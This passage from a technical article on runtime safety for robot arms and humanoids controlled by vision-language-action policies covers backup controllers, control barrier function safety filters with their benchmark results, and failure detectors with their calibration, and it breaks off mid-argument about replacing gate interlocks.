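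A half-finished process can also become more dangerous while the robot stands still. An arm that stops while holding a hot part above a plastic belt may start a fire, and one that stops halfway through opening a box may leave a blade exposed where somebody will reach in. The Australian haul trucks that braked whenever they lost the network often slid out of their lanes. When stopping is unsafe, the backup has to complete a short sequence, such as putting the part on a metal tray or retracting the blade, and engineers have to verify that sequence from every point where the policy might hand over control.

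*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most work on runtime assurance protects the vehicle itself, for instance from collisions. It proposes checking whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a command, reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. A factory monitor could similarly block the VLA from starting to heat a part unless the backup could finish or undo the job once heating had begun. This check requires far more knowledge of the task than a check on speed and distance, and some of the old program's content would return as part of the monitor.

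### Robots that fall without power

Cutting the power is especially problematic for a two-legged robot because it needs its motors to stay upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If one fails completely, it is likely to topple or slump, trapping whatever is underneath. A robot of that height can hit someone about 1.6 metres from its feet as it falls, even if it was standing still when the fault occurred.

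The backup for such a robot has to keep it balanced while it stops walking, lower it into a stable kneeling or sitting position, and only then cut the power. This resembles a category 1 stop but is far more demanding. The joint motors, battery, tilt sensors and balancing software all have to work throughout, so they become part of the protection. If a person is caught in the robot's arm, an emergency stop that cuts the power may free them but also drop the 66 kg robot on them. If the balancing software is a learned policy, a learned component is performing a safety function, which raises separate certification questions.

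A wheeled base with a low centre of gravity avoids most of this, as long as the robot stays upright without power. It can't climb stairs or steps, but few factory floors require that. On such floors, legs make the safety problem harder, and the robot's resemblance to a person is not a good enough reason to choose them.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concerned physical safety, including falls and hardware failures, and that the adaptation of safety standards lagged behind the technology. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* ("China leads the drafting! World's first international standard for legged robots published"; Li, 2026) reports on a standard that rates how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A good rating is useful evidence that a robot seldom falls, but it doesn't establish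 what happens to people nearby when the robot falls.

The planned safety standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. According to ISO's original proposal, the new standard is needed because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

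The standard's limited scope matters for generalist policies. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by a human operator. It also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A humanoid that picked up the can of solvent could fall and spill it, and the standard would cover only the fall. A second part, on integrating such robots into a site, is to follow.

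By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 had moved from a working draft in January to consultation on a committee draft (ISO stage 30.20). A wider vote and final approval follow. Novanta, a supplier, takes part in the working group, and its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Until the standard is final, each manufacturer has to justify its own method of bringing a balancing robot to rest.

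### When the connection to the model drops

If a VLA runs in the cloud, losing the network removes the task controller in the middle of a movement. The robot may still have some actions left to execute from the last chunk it received. With half a second of actions at 1 m/s, the arm could travel 50 cm based on images from before the connection failed, and then it would have no further instructions.

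The monitor and the backup therefore have to be on the machine, like the geofence computer. The monitor also needs a timer so that it can reject late actions, because an action that was safe when the model computed it may be unsafe 300 milliseconds later. It should keep checking the rest of the chunk against current measurements, and hand over to the backup before the chunk runs out if no new chunk has arrived. The software that keeps a legged robot upright also has to be on board.

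Network dropouts can also trigger the backup far more often than the policy's mistakes do. Suppose the network fails once an hour, each failure leaves the machine in a position that requires the backup, and the backup fails once in 1,000 attempts. The machine would then be unprotected about once every 1,000 hours, even if the policy never issued an unsafe command. The site can reduce that rate by improving the network or running the model on a local computer.

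When the connection returns, the robot needs a fresh chunk of actions and, if someone could have approached in the meantime, a release from outside the danger zone, just as it does after a gate has been opened.

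## Safety filters that correct each action

A *safety filter* changes each commanded action as little as possible so that a stated constraint holds. A backup controller takes over completely, even when a small change to the policy's command would have been enough. Suppose somebody leaves a toolbox beside the fixture in the bracket cell, and the VLA keeps steering the arm slightly too close to it. The backup would brake and retract the arm each time, whereas a safety filter would push the arm a few centimetres to one side and let the VLA continue.

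### How a barrier function slows the arm

Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in every state $x$ the engineers count as safe and negative in all others. A filter that prevents collisions can use the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle as $h$.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a safe set if $h$ never decreases at the edge of the set, where $h = 0$. A rule that applies only at the edge doesn't help much with a robot arm, which could arrive there at full speed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which limits how fast $h$ may fall anywhere in the set:

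$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the clearance may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires $h$ to increase.

In every control cycle, the filter takes the policy's command $u_{\text{VLA}}$ and looks for the closest command that satisfies the condition:

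$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the policy's command already satisfies the safety condition, the filter passes the command on unchanged. The calculation is a small *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve within a few milliseconds.

In one dimension, let $h$ be the clearance and $v$ the speed towards the obstacle, so that $dh/dt = -v$. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, a gain of 10 per second, the condition becomes

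$$v \le 10\,h.$$

The arm may approach at up to 0.5 m/s at 5 cm of clearance and up to 0.1 m/s at 1 cm. If the VLA commands 0.3 m/s, the filter does nothing until the clearance falls to 3 cm, then slows the arm progressively. A filter that runs 20 times a second lets the arm cover at most half of the remaining clearance in each cycle, so it gets closer without touching. With a gain above 20, the arm could cover all of the remaining clearance in a single cycle.

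The filter limits only the part of the movement towards the obstacle. Suppose the VLA commands 0.4 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways at a clearance of 1 cm. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm slides around the obstacle. If the command points straight at the obstacle, it has no sideways part, so the arm stops in front of it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about unwanted resting points like this one.

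The calculation also assumes that the arm moves at the commanded speed. At a clearance of 20 cm the condition permits 2 m/s, but an arm that brakes at 5 m/s², as in the backup example, would need 40 cm to stop. The engineer therefore has to cap the speed or use a barrier function that accounts for braking.

### An obstacle 2 cm closer than the camera shows

The filter uses the estimated clearance. If the camera places the obstacle 2 cm too far away, the computed $h$ is still 2 cm when the arm touches the obstacle, and the condition permits an approach at 0.2 m/s. The arm can hit the obstacle at that speed even though every command satisfied the constraint and the logged $h$ stayed positive.

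Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed how to restore the guarantee if the engineer knows an upper bound $\epsilon$ on the error. Their condition subtracts a margin that grows with $\epsilon$. For the one-dimensional arm, with $\hat h$ as the estimated clearance, it reduces to

$$v \le 10\,(\hat h-\epsilon).$$

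If $\epsilon$ is 3 cm, an estimated clearance of 5 cm permits only 0.2 m/s, and the arm halts before the estimate drops below 3 cm. With the camera's 2 cm error, that leaves 1 cm of real clearance. But the arm can no longer work within an estimated 3 cm of anything it must avoid.

The bound has to hold for every image the camera will record. If an engineer checks 1,000 independent images and finds no error above 3 cm, larger errors could still occur in up to 0.3% of images, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. A filter that runs 20 times a second would use 1,000 images in under a minute.

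### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

In December 2025, *VLSA* introduced AEGIS, a barrier-function filter that engineers can add to an existing VLA without retraining it. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the "single most critical" obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector called GroundingDINO finds the named object in the image and draws a box around it.
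3. Depth data from two cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely errors, then keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, the filter uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as $h$ and corrects the VLA's command with a gain of 10.

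The correction itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the cycle.

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the arm starts clear of it. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the hazard accurately and filtered the points precisely, and that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the gripper. It doesn't cover a second obstacle that the vision-language model didn't name, or a collision between the obstacle and the robot's elbow.

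Discarding 20% of the points can break the assumption that the ellipsoid encloses the object. If every point belongs to a bottle, the farthest ones are at its neck and base, and an ellipsoid around the rest may not cover those parts.

### What AEGIS achieved in simulation

The developers also built SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tabletop tasks with obstacles added near the target or in the arm's path. It has 16 tasks, each with two difficulty levels and 50 episodes per level, for a total of 1,600 episodes. They used π0.5 as the VLA.

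When the gripper could move but not rotate, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9%, and average task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. With full motion, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. The table breaks down the full-motion results by task group, in percent.

| Tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS |
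|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Varied goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Varied object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long tasks | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |

The filter helped the robot finish its job because, without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target. On long tasks with full motion, however, success fell by eight percentage points with the filter, perhaps because more steps give its corrections more chances to disrupt the policy.

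### Why collisions remained

AEGIS still had a collision in 31.1% of full-motion episodes. Its developers attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the vision-language model identified the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the software trimmed too many points. They add that unguarded parts of the arm sometimes hit things, but they don't blame the control logic.

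*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports figures that test this explanation. Agarwal ran a filter built on the same principle on all 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes. With camera-based perception and only the gripper guarded, 31.31% of episodes had a collision. When the filter received the obstacle's exact position and shape from the simulator, the rate fell to 21.94%. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well lowered it to 14.44%.

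By this count, perception errors explain about 30% of the collisions, and the unguarded wrist and forearm explain about 24%. Nearly half of the collisions remained after Agarwal removed both causes, so the AEGIS developers' explanation is incomplete, at least for Agarwal's version of the filter. The elbow and upper arm were still unguarded. The filter also predicts each link's movement only approximately, and the arm holds each command for 50 milliseconds.

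The benchmark records a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, whatever moved it. An object in the gripper can therefore cause a recorded collision by pushing the obstacle, even if the robot never touches it.

### More arm links and moving hazards

Agarwal's full system surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own constraint in the same quadratic program. It follows a moving hazard using optical flow, which tracks small patches of the camera image from frame to frame, and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match every fifth control cycle. The ellipsoid keeps its original shape and orientation, so the method suits a bottle sliding across a table better than one tipping over.

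In simulation, the hazards stood still, circled, moved back and forth or slid away, at up to 50 mm/s. On average over six such conditions, collisions occurred in 65.62% of episodes without a filter, 35.74% with AEGIS, which fixes its obstacle ellipsoid at the start, and 27.27% with the new filter. The new filter reduced the share of episodes in which the robot itself touched the hazard from 53.85% to 13.17%. Task success was about the same, at 61.38% with the new filter and 62.93% without it.

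A real robot arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the placement 13 times without the filter and 11 times with it. The drop in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, but three contacts in 16 episodes is far too many for a device that protects people.

The median error in the position of the ellipsoid's centre was 20.8 mm, close to the 2 cm in the one-dimensional example. The filter tolerated errors of this size fairly well. With the ellipsoid shifted by 25 mm, it still achieved 92% of its original reduction in collisions, probably because an enclosing ellipsoid is usually larger than the object inside it. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a different kind of filter, which simulates several candidate movements and picks a safe one. A median position error of only 3.18 mm removed 70% of that filter's safety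 gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

A wrong name causes an error much larger than a few centimetres. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model produced a plausible but incorrect phrase, so the filter guarded a different object. The filter could then satisfy its constraint while the arm hit the real hazard. The overall collision rate was the same as with correct names, so a builder who looked only at the average would not have noticed the wrong ones.

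### When no safe correction exists

The quadratic program sometimes has no solution, for example when two hazards leave no room between them or one approaches faster than the arm can retreat. If the filter finds no command that meets the safety condition, Agarwal's system logs the event and executes the policy's original command unchanged.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that commands an emergency stop instead. Stopping is a better default, but it doesn't help if the hazard keeps approaching. A complete solution needs a verified backup, which Agarwal lists as future work. Agarwal presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a consequence of the proof.

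A moving hazard causes trouble even when the program has a solution. Suppose the VLA keeps pushing the arm towards a hazard that approaches at 50 mm/s. Agarwal's condition uses the hazard's latest position but not its speed. With a gain of 10, the arm retreats at 50 mm/s only once $h$ has fallen to −5 mm, when the modelled shapes already overlap. If $w$ is the hazard's speed, the condition

$$v \le 10\,h-w$$

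starts the retreat 5 mm before contact and prevents the overlap. The engineer then needs a reliable estimate of $w$ as well.

### Guarding the whole arm and what it carries

The system in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) detects obstacles without naming them. It divides the space around the robot into small cubes and uses depth sensors to mark which cubes contain something. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation from physics, to obtain a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space, and uses this function as $h$. The filter applies the condition at several hundred points spread over the whole arm, with a buffer around the obstacles to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the object.

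On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% for π0.5 alone to 91.2%. AEGIS reached 73.0% in the same tests, even though they gave it the correct obstacle names. They also changed how the benchmark detects collisions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Without the extra points around the held object, their filter reached only 76.7%, which supports the idea that held objects cause many of the collisions that better perception doesn't prevent.

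Fewer collisions did not lead to more completed tasks. With the new filter, the VLA completed 52.1% of episodes without a collision, compared with 54.4% with AEGIS, which is not a meaningful difference. On the tasks with varied objects, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with one. In some of these failures, the VLA kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

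Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the sensors giving a conservative outline of every obstacle. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that no camera saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts with the simulator's simplified shapes that disturbed the arm's motion. They also ran a trial on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, in which a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm transferred a banana twice, and $h$ stayed positive throughout.

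Even this system must distinguish objects the robot is allowed to touch from obstacles, because the gripper can never pick up the banana if it is classed as an obstacle. An object detector finds the banana and the bowl, and the software deletes both from the map. If the detector mistakes a worker's hand for the banana, the software deletes the hand too.

### Corrections that lead the policy into unfamiliar states

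With AEGIS, the arm sometimes avoided the obstacle but then failed at the task. The filter had pushed the arm to a height rare in the training data, and from there the policy behaved erratically. Because the filter causes this distribution shift, the shift can occur even in a cell where the lighting, parts and camera never change.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real arm, using a filter based on AEGIS. The robot had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They trained π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task and ran 20 episodes for each combination in the table.

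| Demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free (%) | Sponge success (%) | Drawer success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Direct path only | Yes | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct and varied paths, no blocking obstacle | Yes | 100 | 65 | 75 |
| Direct path and paths around obstacles | Yes | 100 | 75 | 90 |

With ordinary training data, the filter prevented every collision, but the robot succeeded in only one of 20 attempts. Training on varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even when they were recorded with no obstacle in the way. The number of demonstrations was the same in every case, so the improvement came from their variety. The filter had less effect on a second model, GR00T N1.5, whose success rate fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task but changed little on the sponge task.

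The policies still needed the filter even with the better training data. When Huang and colleagues switched it off on the sponge task, the two policies with varied training collided in 20% and 35% of episodes with familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 65% with unfamiliar ones.

Across both models, there were no collisions in 240 filtered episodes with familiar obstacles. If the episodes were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.25% on the collision rate per episode. Each scene had a single, clearly visible obstacle, which is much easier for the perception software than a cluttered table.

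The bracket cell's operator should therefore record some transfers along detours as well as the shortest path. After updating the VLA, the site has to test it with the filter on, because the new version may handle the filter's corrections less well.

Changing the command as little as possible has another drawback, because it leaves the arm near the boundary of the safe set. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared minimal barrier-function corrections with retreating. Under three definitions of the danger zone, the minimal corrections led to hazard rates 9 to 14 percentage points higher than retreating did. When a mistake would have severe consequences, a larger correction may be worth the lost time.

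### Reading the target from the policy's own attention

Park and colleagues propose a different way to decide what the robot may touch. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every object it can track as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for. It identifies that object from an attention head, a part of the transformer that controls how strongly the output draws on each patch of the image. In π0.5, one head usually focuses on the target. Reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds, so KNOWS can update the target in every control cycle. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats every tracked object as an obstacle.

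Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of episodes, compared with 71% for a filter that received the obstacle's exact position only at the start. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than that filter, with collisions in about 27% of episodes compared with 21%.

This comparison can't show how much the attention head contributed, because KNOWS also tracks every object, while the other filter tracks none. Agarwal's filter follows moving hazards without reading the policy's internals.

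The attention head also makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to check. Suppose the VLA is supposed to pick up a reel of components but reaches for a can of solvent. Its attention is probably on the can, so KNOWS would remove the can from the list of obstacles. This is a common-cause failure, because the same error causes the wrong movement and disables the protection against it. The rule for unclear cases doesn't help if the policy's attention is clearly on the wrong object.

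The study's data suggest that the signal is weakest when the policy is doing badly. In 80 episodes of long tasks, a randomly chosen success had a higher score for early attention to the correct target than a randomly chosen failure up to 93% of the time, depending on the measure. Park and colleagues see an advantage here, because a better policy should also give a better filter, and they acknowledge that the method's efficacy is "tethered to the underlying model's quality". This dependence is a serious drawback for a safety argument, because the filter is likely to be least reliable when it is most needed. Retraining the policy may also change what the chosen attention head responds to, so a site would have to validate the filter again after every update.

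An integrator could still use the attention signal in a way that only adds protection. The site could keep a fixed list of objects the robot may touch and have a separate sensor confirm which one is in front of the gripper. If the attention head selected a different object, the arm would stop. An error in the policy could cause a needless stop, but it could not exempt an obstacle from the safety filter.

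### Where the unproved part now lies

A barrier function mathematically guarantees that the guarded parts of the arm will not touch the modelled obstacles, whatever policy is used. This holds if the arm starts clear of the obstacles, follows the corrected commands, and always has a safe correction available.

The difficulty has moved from the policy to constructing $h$. Software has to determine which objects count as obstacles, where their surfaces are, what the gripper is holding and what it may touch. AEGIS uses a vision-language model and a learned detector for the first two, and nobody has proved a limit on the errors of either model. As with the clamp, no formula defines the set of images that show a milk carton.

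How much this matters depends on the hazard. The fixture in the bracket cell is bolted to the floor, so the integrator can get its position from a survey, and the joint encoders give the arm's position. A filter can therefore keep the arm away from the fixture without a camera. Its remaining assumptions are about encoder accuracy, the size of the part in the gripper and the arm's ability to brake, all of which engineers can measure.

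*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same mathematics to robots that work alongside people. Although people move, safety-rated scanners can measure their distance from the robot without a neural network.

The filter still needs a camera or depth sensor to detect a toolbox left on the table. In the full-motion SafeLIBERO tests, filters that used realistic or simulated sensing to avoid stationary obstacles still had collisions in roughly 9% to 31% of episodes. Those scenes deliberately put an obstacle in or near the arm's path, so the rate in an ordinary cell should be much lower, but these results aren't enough to calculate it. Such a filter can reduce damage and interruptions while the gate interlock continues to protect the worker. It will not prevent a semantic hazard, such as carrying water over a control cabinet, unless an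 engineer has written a rule against it into $h$.

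## Failure detectors for learned policies

A *failure detector* estimates, while the robot works, whether the task is going wrong. It is meant for problems such as a poor grasp, for which nobody has a formula that a safety filter could enforce. It usually computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unlike an interlock, it does not measure a physical condition such as an open gate, and unlike a safety filter, it does not change the commanded action. Its alarm therefore helps only if another part of the machine responds.

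### Signs that a run is failing

A VLA's last layer produces a long list of numbers, called features, from which the model computes the action. *SAFE* (2025) found that these features often differ between successful and failed runs, even across tasks. Its detector, also called SAFE, is a small separate network that reads the features at every step. The developers trained it on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond of computing time.

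Disagreement among sampled actions is another sign. A policy like π0.5 can generate many different chunks from the same images. A wide spread isn't necessarily bad, because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be good plans. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sort the sampled positions into small boxes and calculate the entropy

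$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in box $c$. If 32 samples split evenly between two boxes, the entropy is 1. If each lands in a box of its own, the entropy is 5, which suggests that the policy has no clear plan. Sampling takes time, however. In the SAFE experiments, generating 10 samples instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

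*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares successive chunks instead. Each chunk overlaps the previous one, so the policy plans the overlapping moments twice. If the two plans keep differing, the policy is probably behaving erratically.

A detector can also flag unfamiliar input. Römer and colleagues feed the policy's image features to two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its output on images from successful runs. The two outputs differ more when the images are unfamiliar. But a policy may still succeed on unfamiliar input. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, three detectors based on similarity to familiar images flagged every successful run.

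A vision-language model can judge whether a robot is making progress. Agia and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o a video of the run, a description of the task and the time elapsed. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer. When they sent a single image instead of a video, it classed every run as a failure.

The shape of the commanded motion is the easiest signal to obtain, because software can calculate it without access to the policy or the camera. How well it detects failures depends on the policy's design.

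### Setting the alarm threshold

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using runs that succeeded. Suppose the integrator records 99 successful bracket transfers, notes the highest score in each and sorts the 99 numbers. For a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th smallest. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only in places 96 to 100, so the chance is 5%. With $n$ runs and a target of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

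$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

With 10 runs and a 5% target, $k$ is 11, but there are only ten scores. Setting the threshold at the highest one guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both calibrated their real-robot tests on 10 runs. Even with 99 runs, the 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the integrator might have recorded. For one particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

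The calculation does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector with random scores would meet the 5% target and miss 95% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would also require calibrating on failed runs. An integrator is unlikely to have enough failed runs for rare accidents.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that calibration runs and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they differ only by chance, but runs of unseen tasks are not available for calibration. When SAFE's developers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) aimed for 5% false alarms and got about 7% with a simple detector that detects when the arm stops moving, and 26.5%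 with one modelled on SAFE.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. This improved detection with every policy they tried. But on a real arm controlled by π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose only from 0.41 to 0.54. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because that policy failed so often.

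### How many failures detectors catch, and how early

Agia and colleagues' detector, Sentinel, both compares successive chunks and uses the vision-language model, and it raises an alarm if either check finds a problem. They tested it on diffusion policies, which generate movements much as π0.5's action expert does. In simulated tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted, comparing chunks alone caught 44% of failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and wrongly flagged one of 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, the true share of misses could be as high as 26%.

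Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the sampled actions are also inconsistent with one another. It needs no examples of failure. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks, with alarm time as a share of the time allowed for the task.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught (%) | Successful runs flagged (%) | Average alarm time (%) |
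|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, best-scoring threshold | 91 | 35 | 30 |
| Both signs, threshold with a proof | 72 | 16 | 47 |
| Either sign, best-scoring threshold | 93 | 57 | 20 |

FIPER's headline result uses a threshold that its proof about false alarms doesn't cover. The threshold that the proof covers gave fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of failures. It still led to alarms in 16% of successful runs, above the targets of 1% to 10%. Many test runs took place under altered conditions, which the proof excludes. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated part of the detector on the same runs, but the proof requires separate ones.

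FIPER tested single-task policies, whereas SAFE tested several VLAs. On a real arm, SAFE recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and withheld three of the tasks from the detector's training. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with 50% expected from random guessing. The detector reached 87% on the tasks it had trained on but only 64% on new ones, where a generalist policy most needs a failure detector.

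People also watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. With one VLA, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had barely moved by then, so the score probably reflected how hard the task or scene was for that policy.

Elapsed time can make a detector look better than it is. All 262 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded ended when time ran out, so a clock alone separated them perfectly from the shorter, successful runs. The AUC of the detector that looks for lack of movement fell from 98% to 64% when the researchers scored it only on the early part of each run. SAFE avoided this problem in its LIBERO tests by scoring all runs of a task at the same point in time.

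### Different designs, different signatures

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares the motion commands of three policy designs in simulation. VQ-BeT assembles movements from a learned vocabulary, Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into a smooth path, and ACT produces whole chunks of actions directly. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for predicting failure from each signal.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
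|---|---|---|---|
| How often the commanded motion reverses | 93 | 91 | 79 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 88 | 69 | 41 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 69 | 52 | 41 |

Frequent reversals predicted failure in all three designs, presumably because the policy was wavering. Jerk predicted failure well for VQ-BeT but did worse than chance for Diffusion Policy. A site that switches to a VLA that generates actions differently may therefore need a new detector as well as new tests of the policy.

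Gupta found that speed violations were a weak predictor of task success, so a speed limit is a poor failure detector, though it is still worth enforcing to limit stopping distance. Gupta describes Diffusion Policy's failures as smooth but stalled, yet counting stalled steps predicted them no better than chance.

These results may not carry over to industrial VLAs. The three policies have between 38 and 262 million parameters, and Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0. ACT ran on a different task from the other two, which makes the three policies harder to compare. Gupta calculated each signal over a whole run, so the study doesn't show how early an alarm would have come.

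### Judging a movement before it starts

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk of actions before the robot executes it. A network receives the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and the proposed chunk, and estimates whether the chunk is valid. If the network rejects the chunk, the policy generates another, up to five.

In 10,000 simulated runs on each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised a VLA's average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among five candidates did not consistently improve success, so the gain came from the network's assessments. The 30.8% baseline was very low for LIBERO, though. Each check took 184 milliseconds, and the checks and extra chunks together raised the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

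On separate test data, the network let through 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. A chunk counted as invalid if another learned model, trained to predict future reward, gave it a poor score, so the 2% measures agreement with that model and may differ from the rate at which harmful movements get through.

If the network rejects all five candidates, the robot executes the one with the best predicted score. So when every candidate is unsafe, the case Wan and colleagues analysed for software gates, an unsafe movement always reaches the motors. The system also skips the check during the first 20 steps of a run. An integrator who wanted to use it for protection would have to replace the forced choice with a verified backup and cover the first 20 steps.

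### Three false stops an hour

Suppose a cell runs 60 tasks an hour, the policy fails in one task out of 100, and the detector catches 90% of those failures but also raises false alarms on 5% of successful tasks. The cell then has about 0.54 justified alarms and 2.97 false ones an hour, so only about 15% of alarms are justified. If a person has to enter the cell after each alarm or missed failure, the detector raises visits from 0.6 to about 3.6 an hour. Each visit relies on the gate interlock, and staff who find nothing wrong six times out of seven will soon stop looking carefully.

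Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when stopping and starting again saves time overall. They assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average cost saved per failed run}}{\text{extra cost of a needless reset}}.$$

The tested policies failed in 11% to 14% of runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it did worse than never intervening. For a policy that fails once in 100 tasks, the same penalties for failures and false alarms lower that limit to about 0.2%, or one false alarm in 500 successful tasks. None of the real detectors clearly beat never intervening on the tested policies, although the one modelled on SAFE sometimes did on a deliberately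 weakened policy that failed more often.

This calculation counts only time, and in every failure it includes, a simulated robot ran out of time. Stopping a robot before it damages an expensive fixture is worth far more than saving a few minutes. A detector is therefore easiest to justify where failures cause damage, or where the robot can respond to an alarm without calling anyone, for example by putting the bracket in a reject tray.

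### Whether a detector could replace the gate interlock

A firm that wants to take down its fence might argue as follows:

1. A detector can recognise dangerous situations, including many that no switch measures.
2. Its alarm can stop the arm just as an open gate does.
3. Calibration puts a known limit on its errors.

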